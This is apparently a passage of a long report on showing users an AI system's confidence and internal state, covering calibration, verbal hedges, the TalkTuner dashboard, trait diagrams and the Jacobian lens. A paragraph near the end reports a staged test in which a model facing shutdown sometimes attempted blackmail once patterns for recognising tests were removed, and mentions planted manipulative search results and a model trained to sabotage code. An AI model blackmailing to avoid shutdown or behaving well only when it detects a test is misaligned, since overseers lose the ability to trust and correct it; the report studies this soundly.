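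These probabilities are harder to interpret for longer text. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, point out that the probability of a model generating an output may not be what users mean by uncertainty. A model might split its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", making each look doubtful even though they are the same answer.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how many answers have the same meaning. If eight out of ten agree, the confidence is 80%. This avoids the problem of wording, but a mistake the model makes every time scores 100%.

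Designers can also train a separate estimator on answers that people have marked right or wrong. The estimator might use the text or the activity inside the model's network. Steyvers and colleagues cite work by Azaria and Mitchell in which a model's internal state distinguished truthful statements from lies. Such an estimator needs many marked answers, and it may fail on questions unlike those it was trained on.

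The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. The model generates this percentage as text, and it may not match the probabilities the model used to produce its answer. According to Steyvers and colleagues, this method has been less accurate than reading the model's probabilities directly, although asking the model to reason step by step helps.

### Calibration and discrimination

A system's confidence is calibrated if the system is right in 80% of the cases where it shows 80% confidence, 60% of the cases where it shows 60%, and so on. Calibrated trust is a separate concept that describes the user's attitude rather than the system's figures.

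To measure it, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average difference, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score is the average of (c − y)² over individual answers, where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures.

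Discrimination is how well the confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure isolates it, so researchers use the area under the curve (AUC, also called AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The table compares four invented systems. Each answers 100 questions and gets 70 right.

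| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 50 answers (45 right), 50% for the rest (25 right) | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 99% for the same 50 answers, 80% for the rest | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.74 |

In the last row, the 50 answers given at 99% confidence are right 90% of the time, and the 50 given at 80% are right half the time. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.195. The system in the second row is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence is the same for every answer, so users can't tell from it which answers to check. The system in the last row is badly overconfident, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as that of the system in the row above.

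### When a stated 90% makes the user worse off

Suppose a user gets advice from each of these systems. On her own, she has a 75% chance of being right on any question, and she knows this. She follows the system's answer when its stated confidence is above 75% and her own when it is below.

| Stated confidence | What she does | Right answers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | Accepts everything | 70 |
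| 70% every time | Keeps her own answers | 75 |
| 90% or 50% | Accepts only the answers at 90% | 45 + 37.5 = 82.5 |
| 99% or 80% | Accepts everything | 70 |

With the first system, she gets five more questions wrong than she would without help. Her choice is sensible given what the screen shows, since 90% is more than 75%, but the system is right only 70% of the time.

She could be more careful and change her answer only when the evidence favours it. On yes-or-no questions, if her mistakes are independent of the system's, they will disagree in 40% of cases. The system is right and she is wrong in 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5% of cases, and she is right and the system is wrong in 0.75 × 0.3 = 22.5%. The system is therefore right in only 44% of their disagreements. If she used the stated 90% instead of 70%, she would calculate that it was right in 75% of them and give way.

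Only the third system raises her score above what she or the system could achieve alone, because it is both calibrated and able to separate its stronger answers from its weaker ones. The fourth separates them equally well, but its confidence figures are so inflated that she never sees a reason to refuse an answer.

### How well language models do

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents on two sets of tasks, one in simulated customer service and the other requiring web browsing and file handling. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved in customer service, but not on the browsing tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.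 A recent model's stated confidence may therefore be closer, on average, to its actual success rate without the model being better at identifying which tasks it failed.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier work on factual questions and finds AUC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. It illustrates the effect with a model that is wrong 25% of the time. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also mean withholding more than half of the correct ones.

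Models can also be underconfident. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 tended to be overconfident on multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o mini was somewhat underconfident on short trivia questions.

### Five ways to show the same forecast

A designer also has to choose a format for stating confidence. In an invented example, the air traffic program forecasts that QF001 will arrive at 18:57 (70%) or 19:02 (30%), and the landing slot is at 19:00.

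| Format | What the controller sees | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 70% chance of arriving early | How early |
| Verbal hedge | Probably early | The size of the chance |
| Range | Between 18:57 and 19:02 | Which end is likelier |
| Frequency picture | Seven dots at 18:57 and three at 19:02 | Differences smaller than one in ten |
| List of alternatives | 18:57 (70%), 19:02 (30%) | Possibilities the program didn't consider |

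Kim and colleagues note that numbers and graphics are precise but that people, including experts, often misinterpret them. People tend to find verbal hedges more intuitive. However, Kim and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that support the more exact formats. Prabhudesai and colleagues showed people who were valuing houses a quantile dot plot, in which each dot stands for an equal share of the possible outcomes. The plot made them slow down and think more analytically. Bansal and colleagues found that a numerical confidence score improved performance in classifying the sentiment of texts and answering questions. Since these experiments used different tasks and systems, they don't show which format is better.

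Listing the alternatives can show users that a decision was close. In a toy example by Steyvers and colleagues, a model picks answer C with a confidence of only 0.46, and the correct answer is one of the other options. A person who reads only the explanation for C is 95% confident in it. Seeing the other options and their probabilities could have warned that person.

Verbal hedges can have effects that their designers don't expect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% for "I'm quite sure it's". It was 68% for "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular level of confidence. The published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But "pretty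 sure" and "quite sure", which a designer might have used interchangeably, differed by 40 percentage points.

### Scores for answers, steps and words

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, therefore compared scores at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no indication of uncertainty, and another saw one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that scored the main claim and each argument for or against it. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

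The researchers took the scores for whole answers and arguments from the model's own statements, then adjusted the argument scores. They based the shading on token probabilities. If a model builds a word from three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the word's probability is their geometric mean, 0.71, and its uncertainty is 29%.

| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
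|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Shading the words made people agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong, much like display A in the earlier example. Most words in fluent text are easy to predict, so an answer with little shading may look well supported even when its central claim is false. None of the displays significantly changed people's accuracy or the gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

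People checked the answers less often when they saw the diagram. They clicked on a source in 31.8% of cases and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% without any uncertainty display. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge reliability instead of looking for outside evidence. Relying on it would be reasonable if the scores were dependable, but the researchers deliberately left them as the models and methods produced them, including confident scores for wrong answers. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of detail, because each level of detail had its own calculation method and graphic.

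### Hedging and underreliance

Kim and colleagues tested verbal hedges on 404 people, using eight difficult medical questions. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half were wrong. For two groups, the researchers replaced the opening "Yes" or "No" with a hedge in half of the answers. One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and the other saw general ones ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…"). A third group saw the answers without hedges, and a fourth had no AI. Everyone could use the internet.

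| | No hedges | First-person | General | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI's answer | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy, while the general hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. The last two rows, which come from an exploratory analysis, suggest that hedging reduced overreliance without making people reject right answers overall. People who got hedged advice still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people with no AI.

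The researchers assigned these hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. Since the AI was wrong half the time, extra checking was usually worthwhile.

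With a more accurate system, random hedges could lead users to more wrong answers. In the group with general hedges, when the AI was right, a hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1%, a drop of 11.7 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%, a gain of 15.2 points. If the AI were wrong only 20% of the time, hedging every answer would change accuracy by 0.2 × 15.2 − 0.8 × 11.7, a loss of about 6 points. To break even at that error rate, hedges would have to be about three times as common among wrong answers as among right ones. The estimates are rough, and first-person hedges lowered accuracy on right answers by less, but the calculation shows why underreliance is a serious objection to hedging everything. The objection weakens as the system gets better at identifying its own errors.

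*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) also found that hedged advice reduced overreliance. People accepted wrong moves 20.7 percentage points less often than with an unhedged description, a barely significant difference (p = .049), and rated the advice as 27.3 points less confident. When people could see the board, they decided about as well as with hedged advice but rated the advice as much more confident. People can therefore detect bad advice without perceiving the adviser as uncertain, if they can check the advice themselves.

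### Confidence people infer from an explanation

If a system displays no confidence, people infer it from the text. Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 people 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people generally overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal confidence figures reached 0.75 to 0.78, so those figures contained useful information that the explanations didn't convey.

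Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the second experiment, the AUC for this was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

The researchers also varied the wording between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure", and people were more confident when the wording was more certain. To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence, they analysed only the ratings where it did. In this subset, people's judgements were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, because no participant had a session where the wording matched throughout. People in such a session might learn to rely on the wording more, which could improve or worsen their judgements.

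Knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell a person what the right answer is. In the multiple-choice experiments, people kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right in only 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. An earlier study, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, similarly found in two experiments that confidence scores for individual predictions helped people calibrate their trust but were not enough to improve joint decisions. The researchers argue that improvement may also depend on whether people know things that make up for the AI's errors. Kim and colleagues' participants could find such knowledge online, which may be why hedging improved their answers.

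### Showing a measured record instead

Designers could show how often a model has been right in tests instead of relying on its own claims. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, distinguish this historical performance from confidence, the system's estimate for the current case. An overall record doesn't show which outputs are wrong, which was the problem for the controller who knew only that her program was 80% reliable. The researchers also point out that the current case may not resemble the tests.

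In the earlier example, replacing "90%" with the measured 70% would stop the user from following bad advice, but her score would only return to 75. Measuring accuracy separately for groups of similar cases can raise it further. When the fourth system said it was 99% sure, it was right 90% of the time, and when it said 80%, it was right half the time. If the screen showed 90% and 50% instead, she would accept only the first group of answers and score 82.5. The cases would still be grouped by the model's stated confidence, but the percentages she saw would come from measured results.

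Some indirect evidence supports showing users how often the system has been right in similar cases. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy showed people a "confidence" that, according to Cancro and colleagues, was historical performance on similar cases, given as "correct N times out of 10". Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiments therefore suggest that a measured record can help people calibrate their trust, but they didn't compare it with the model's own stated confidence. A direct test would give two groups the same advice, show one the model's stated confidence and the other its measured accuracy in similar cases, and record how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

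A general warning is a weaker substitute for stating how sure the system is. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, gave some of their 500 participants detailed information about the risks of language models and others only a standard disclaimer. Everyone then viewed prepared conversations on health topics. The detailed information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but overall it didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Only those who knew more about AI felt more confident with the information than with the disclaimer. The experiment didn't test whether anyone made better decisions.

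Measuring a record accurately is also difficult. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Including the faulty tasks made the agents look less well calibrated, partly because the answer key marked some correct solutions as wrong. The same agent could also succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, and rewording the instructions could change its results.

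Small samples add uncertainty. If a system was right in seven out of ten similar cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 40% to 89%. With 70 out of 100, it runs from about 60% to 78%, which still includes the user's own accuracy of 75%. Narrower groups of similar cases are more relevant to her decision, but each contains fewer results, and an update to the model can make all the results out of date.

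## Dashboards that show a system's internal state

A confidence figure doesn't show the assumptions behind an answer, such as the user's age or income. If a chatbot plans a holiday for a tight budget but the user has plenty of money, the plan may be good advice for someone else but not for that user. Several research groups have therefore tried to extract such assumptions from a system and show them to the user.

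### A model of the user and a model of the system

*The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) proposed that chatbots should have dashboards, as cars do, that show their internal state in real time. The proposal rests on the conjectures that neural networks contain interpretable models of the things they deal with, even when no engineer built these in, and that simplified data on those models would help users.

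Viégas and Wattenberg support the first conjecture by citing a network trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Its activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, contained a representation of the board. They acknowledge that it is also plausible that language models are haphazard collections of statistics. But a few readable models within the network are enough for a dashboard, even without a complete account of the network.

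They expected two of these to matter in most systems. The user model is the network's representation of the person it is interacting with. (A user's mental model, by contrast, is the user's idea of the system.) The system model is the network's representation of itself, including whether it is producing fiction or fact.

A conversation in Portuguese suggested that ChatGPT might have an internal model of its user. Portuguese speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. ChatGPT used masculine forms for one user, even when she asked for help choosing formal clothes, and switched to feminine forms after she mentioned a dress. In English, she would have seen no sign of the switch, although the clothing advice might have depended on which gender ChatGPT assumed.

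Viégas and Wattenberg had not tested the idea on users or found either model in a large system. They expected users to dislike some accurate readings, such as a programming assistant's estimate of their skill. They also thought unstable readings were worth showing, because a user who saw a reading keep changing between "adult" and "child" would know to state her age.

### How TalkTuner reads the user model

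In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built a working dashboard called TalkTuner. This Chen is not the one who proposed the SAT model. The team used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot model from Meta, because they could access its activations. The dashboard shows estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

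To find these estimates, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had no suitable human data, so they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations with imaginary users. One instruction was to make the user male and ensure that the conversation reflected this. They then had GPT-4 guess each attribute from the text. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not reliably judge education.

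The next step was to train linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a network's activations. At the end of each conversation, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. Each layer, or stage of processing, gave them 5,120 numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

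p(X) = σ(⟨X, θ⟩), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here X is the list of activations, θ is the list of weights, and ⟨X, θ⟩ is the total. Training adjusts the weights so that the probability is high for conversations with the label and low for the others. As an invented example, suppose there are only three activations (2, −1 and 0.5) and the weights for "older adult" are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.6. The total is 1.6 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.9, which gives a probability of 71%.

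Each label has its own probe, so the probabilities for one attribute don't have to add up to 100%. A user can score low on both "male" and "female", for example, or high on both.

### Changing the reading to see whether the answer changes

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers changed the activations and looked at the effect on the answers. A probe's weights define a direction, and moving the activations along it changes the probe's reading:

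new activations = x + Nv

In this formula, x is the original list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and N is the strength of the push. In the example with three activations, a push of strength 2 raises the probability of "older adult" from 71% to about 96%.

The researchers trained a second set of probes, the control probes, for this purpose. The first set, the reading probes, uses activations from a point where the model is completing a sentence about the user. The control probes use activations from the end of the user's message, just before the model answers.

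For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question by pushing the activations in ten of the model's layers towards opposite labels, such as "female" and "male". They then asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its label. Random guessing would have been right about half the time.

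| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes: accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes: accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes: successful changes | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes: successful changes | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The accuracy figures are for synthetic conversations kept out of training. The reading probes were slightly more accurate, but the control probes changed the answers more reliably, so a designer who picks the best probe for each job will show the user one direction and let her adjust another. The reading probes' success rates at changing the answers, 80% to 93%, are therefore better evidence than the control probes' rates that the displayed figure reflects something that affects the answers.

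When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the chatbot's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on that estimate.

The tests compared opposite labels and used a strong push along these directions. They show that the directions can change the model's answers, but not how much the model's ordinary estimates affect its answers in a normal conversation.

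### Nineteen people with the dashboard

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner. All had a university degree, 16 were students or researchers, and most had a background in science or technology. They asked the chatbot for help choosing a party outfit, planning a trip and designing an exercise programme. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard, and one with a dashboard whose readings they could change.

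After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on synthetic conversations. Even 78% is weak evidence of how well the probes work. All 19 participants had a degree, 11 were women and at least 17 were between 18 and 34, so a display that showed "adult", "college" and "female" to everyone would have scored at least 82%. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). The researchers did not ask about socioeconomic status, so they could not check the dashboard's reading of it.

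A reading can be wrong about the user and still accurately reflect the system's internal state. Chen and colleagues saw this several times. In one case, a man noticed that the dashboard had him as female while the chatbot was suggesting dresses, so the wrong label explained the advice. A user can easily check whether the dashboard is right about her age, but to check whether her age affected the answer, she needs to be able to change the reading and compare the answers.

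Participants used the controls to make such comparisons, and nearly half found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day itinerary after he moved the setting for his socioeconomic status towards "low". Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. A fourth, a woman, also got better answers that way and said it made her sad that the settings that produced them didn't match her profile.

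These discoveries often lowered trust in the chatbot, which seems reasonable. But ten participants linked their trust to the user model's accuracy, and trusted the chatbot more when the model was right. This is a weaker basis for trust, because a chatbot can estimate a traveller's age correctly and still be wrong about the flights. Lee and See observed that people judge a system's performance partly by how sensible its process looks.

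Five participants said it was uncomfortable to see the chatbot's inferences about them, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants generally wanted to see the user model (6.11 out of 7) and to have the controls (6.00). They were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chat window, and they also felt more in control. Five preferred the buttons to describing themselves in a long message. One woman said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see it and be able to adjust it.

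The researchers ran the study to gather reactions and design ideas, and the small, technically trained sample is better suited to that than to drawing general conclusions. They did not measure reliance, so the results don't show whether people with the dashboard rejected more of the bad advice.

### Seeing a chatbot's personality before using it

TalkTuner shows its readings during a conversation, whereas Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested a display that people see before the conversation starts. They asked 80 people to write a system prompt (the instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour) for an emotionally supportive companion. Then 42 of them saw a diagram of how strongly the chatbot was likely to express 16 traits, such as empathy, sycophancy (being too ready to agree) and truthfulness. The other 38 saw only definitions of the traits.

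The researchers calculated the scores from the activations of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they had another model write five pairs of opposite instructions, for instance to respond with compassion or with detachment. They combined these with 40 situations to get 400 responses. They averaged the activations for responses that showed the trait, then subtracted the average for responses that showed its opposite. The result, b, is a direction for the trait. To score a new system prompt, they took the activations a at its last token and measured how far they extended in that direction:

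s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

With only two activations, a = (3, 1) and b = (4, 3), the dot product of a and b is 12 + 3 = 15, the length of b is 5, and the score is 15 / 5 = 3. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that users could compare traits.

To check the method, they scored prompts written to express each trait at levels from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, including empathy and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. These figures show how well the scores follow the level requested in a prompt. The check did not measure how the chatbot will behave in conversation, which a designer needs to know.

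Before seeing any diagram, all participants predicted their chatbot's traits. Their predictions rose and fell with the scores, but on average differed significantly from them for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. Participants expected more empathy and honesty, and less sycophancy, than the scores showed. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But they compared the predictions with the scores, not the conversations, so errors in the scores may explain part of the mismatch. They also acknowledge that the way they converted the ratings may have exaggerated the differences.

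The diagram made little difference to what people did.

| | With diagram | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 |
| Felt they got the character they wanted (out of 7) | 6.21 | 5.97 |
| Trust in the chatbot (out of 7) | 5.60 | 5.13 |

Only the difference in trust was statistically significant (p = .042). The finished chatbots had similar trait scores in both groups, and people who saw the diagram felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour. Participants did not make a second set of trait predictions, so the study measured their confidence in their ability to predict but not whether that ability had improved.

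Even the result for trust is weak. The group with the diagram started out slightly more trusting, and trust did not change significantly more in one group than in the other (p = .437). The trust result was also the only significant one among ten comparisons of questionnaire ratings. If the ten comparisons were independent and there were no real effects, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result.

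Participants nevertheless rated the diagram 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and wanted to see it again (6.05). Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support chatbot, and that people may need several sessions to learn to use the diagram. One participant's experience shows what the diagram might do in a harder task. This participant had asked for truth and honesty, saw in the diagram that these were not a priority, and then received false information from the chatbot. However, the diagram's truthfulness rating comes from the hallucination score, which is the least reliable of the set.

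### A robot that shows how far it trusts its teammate

Both displays have to estimate something that no engineer defined. If designers write an agent's beliefs into its program as variables, as in the air traffic example, they can show the actual values. Centeio Jorge, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Should Your Artificial Teammate Tell You How Much It Trusts You?* with an unusual kind of belief, a robot's estimate of how much it could depend on the person working with it.

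In their computer game, 120 people each had ten minutes to rescue six victims with a simulated robot. Some obstacles and victims needed both partners. The robot kept a trust value for each of three tasks (searching rooms, removing obstacles and rescuing victims):

trust in the person for a task = belief that they can do it + belief that they will do it

The values started at zero, and trust could range from −1 to 1. Both beliefs fell by 0.4 if a person falsely reported finding a critically injured victim, and trust rose if the person came to help when the robot asked. The robot also tracked how consistent its observations were. When it was confident enough that trust was too low, it changed its plan, such as by removing stones alone instead of waiting for help.

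All participants learned how the robot assessed them, but only some could see its assessment. The table shows average ratings out of 5 for participants' trust and satisfaction, and the robot's final belief in their competence. A dash means the value did not differ significantly from that of the group with no display.

| Display | Trust in the robot | Satisfaction | Robot's belief in competence |
|---|---|---|---|
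| None | 3.66 | 3.79 | 0.66 |
| Coloured bars | – | – | 0.80 |
| Bars and graph with explanations | 4.24 | 4.31 | – |
| Message explaining each change | 4.12 | 4.41 | 0.80 |
| Occasional text summaries with explanations | 4.09 | 4.51 | – |
| Occasional charts with explanations | 4.10 | 4.28 | 0.82 |

All four displays with explanations raised trust and satisfaction, while the bars alone did not. But the bars did not differ significantly from any of the other displays, so this doesn't establish that the explanations made the difference. A different student also built each display, so they varied in much more than whether they explained the values.

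The higher competence figures might mean that people worked better, or that they had learned what the robot rewarded. In one message, for example, the robot told them that trust had risen because they had announced a search. They may have learned from this to announce searches, which would raise the figure whether or not they rescued anyone sooner. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they took up the robot's suggestions, the measure closest to reliance.

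The robot's trust was high in every group, so most people saw favourable judgements of themselves. That could make them like the robot more without helping them judge when to rely on it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues say the effect of showing distrust is still an open question. Their example is an artificial co-pilot that correctly judges a person unable to fly in fog and calls for help, while the person is sure they can. They recruited their 120 participants from personal contacts, and 89 had a background related to computer science. A thesis by Dumitrescu (2024), *Communicating trust-based beliefs and decisions in human-AI teams using real-time visual explanations*, also found higher trust and satisfaction, in a comparison with 46 people. The thesis is not independent confirmation, because the conference paper grew out of student projects that included hers.

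### What a probe can get wrong

The robot's bars show the numbers it uses to make decisions, but a probe can find a pattern in the activations that the model doesn't use. For example, if older users in the training conversations often mention grandchildren, a probe for age could score well by detecting these mentions, even if the model's advice would be the same without them. Only a test that changes the activations, like the one for TalkTuner, can show whether the model's answers depend on the pattern the probe found.

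The way researchers take a reading can also affect it. TalkTuner's reading probes use activations from an added sentence about the user's age or gender. That sentence can prompt the model to infer an attribute it might not otherwise have represented in the same form. The dashboard may then show what the model would estimate if asked, which is not necessarily what it used to plan the holiday.

Another problem is that designers choose the labels. TalkTuner divides age into four groups and education into three. It first had a label for non-binary users, but the researchers removed it because the generated conversations, and the probes trained on them, did not separate gender identity from sexual orientation. If a chatbot's advice depended on whether the user seemed anxious, the dashboard's four readings would not show it. A user who saw four correct readings might wrongly think the dashboard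 showed everything the chatbot had inferred about her.

Probes may also fail on cases unlike their training data. The synthetic users in TalkTuner's data were created to display an attribute, so each conversation contained clues to it. Real people who ask for an exercise plan may give no clues, or clues that don't fit the stereotype. The probe has partly learned how language models portray a woman or a person with little money. This could explain why it did worse with real users and why its errors were not spread evenly between men and women.

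### Reading words without choosing labels first

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, have since developed methods that avoid some of these problems. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces one called the Jacobian lens, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The lens lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to produce, either now or later in the text.

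For a given layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 texts, which gives a table J of typical effects. They then apply it to the activations h at any moment:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Jh is a rough estimate of the effect on the final layer, norm rescales it, W gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers read the highest-ranked words. They don't have to label conversations or decide in advance to look for age or gender.

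The researchers also tested whether the model uses what the lens finds. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared on the lens's list just before the model answered. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that the list could be like a scoreboard, which records a game without affecting it. So the researchers replaced the pattern for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", and the model's answer changed to rugby. They also asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared on the list, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

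In a further experiment, the researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that the lens can express and the rest. The first part made up only about 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest. A probe could read the concept accurately from the larger part, even though that part has little effect on what the model reports.

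The larger part of the model's internal state, which the lens can't express, still matters. After the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the part that the lens can express. The model then said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A label on a screen can therefore be faithful for one request and misleading for another about the same passage.

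What the model is asked also affects what the lens can find. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective, and the model supplied one without "adjective" appearing on the list. When the researchers asked beforehand what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared on the list as the model read the same passage. This supports the concern about TalkTuner's added sentence, since asking about a property can make it readable.

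Some findings resemble the system model that Viégas and Wattenberg imagined. "Fictional" appeared on the list when Claude played a character. In a staged test where the model discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down, "fake" and "fictional" appeared before the model wrote anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers removed the patterns linked to recognizing a test. An evaluator who saw those words would have reason to doubt that the good behaviour would carry over to real use.

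An ordinary user would find the same words much harder to interpret. In the staged test, "fake" apparently referred to the situation, but it also appeared when the model read search results planted to manipulate it, and when a version trained to write sabotaged code began an ordinary programming task. A user who saw "fake" beside an answer couldn't tell whether it was a warning about her sources, the scenario or the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues note that the lens shows which concepts are present but not how they relate to one another.

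The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and the researchers can't make sense of some of its lists. Well-practised behaviour can also bypass the patterns it detects, as the Spanish continuation did, so they don't consider it enough to catch a misbehaving model. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main findings on another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He writes in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of invited responses, that he expects the lens to give investigators useful ideas to follow up, but also to miss important things and produce many false positives.

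These experiments tested the readings on models, not on users. Before putting the readings on a dashboard, a designer would have to find out whether users could tell what "fake" referred to, and whether false alarms made them reject good answers. Sentences might be easier to interpret than a list of separate words, and many language models already write out their reasoning in sentences before they answer.

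## Showing a language model's written reasoning

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is text in which a language model tries approaches and checks results before it answers. It is appealing as a display because anyone can read it and the model generates its answer partly from it. But products often show users something else, such as a summary that another model wrote or a post-hoc explanation, which a model writes after the answer is fixed.

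*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) gives a raw trace, a summary and a post-hoc explanation for the same exam problem, an integral. The raw trace, from DeepSeek's model R1, contains a shortcut for integrals of this form, a doubt about whether it always holds, and a proof of it before the solution continues. The summary states and applies the shortcut but leaves out the doubt and the proof. The post-hoc explanation reads like a textbook solution. A different model, DeepSeek V3, generated it from only the problem, R1's answer and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct.

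### What current products return

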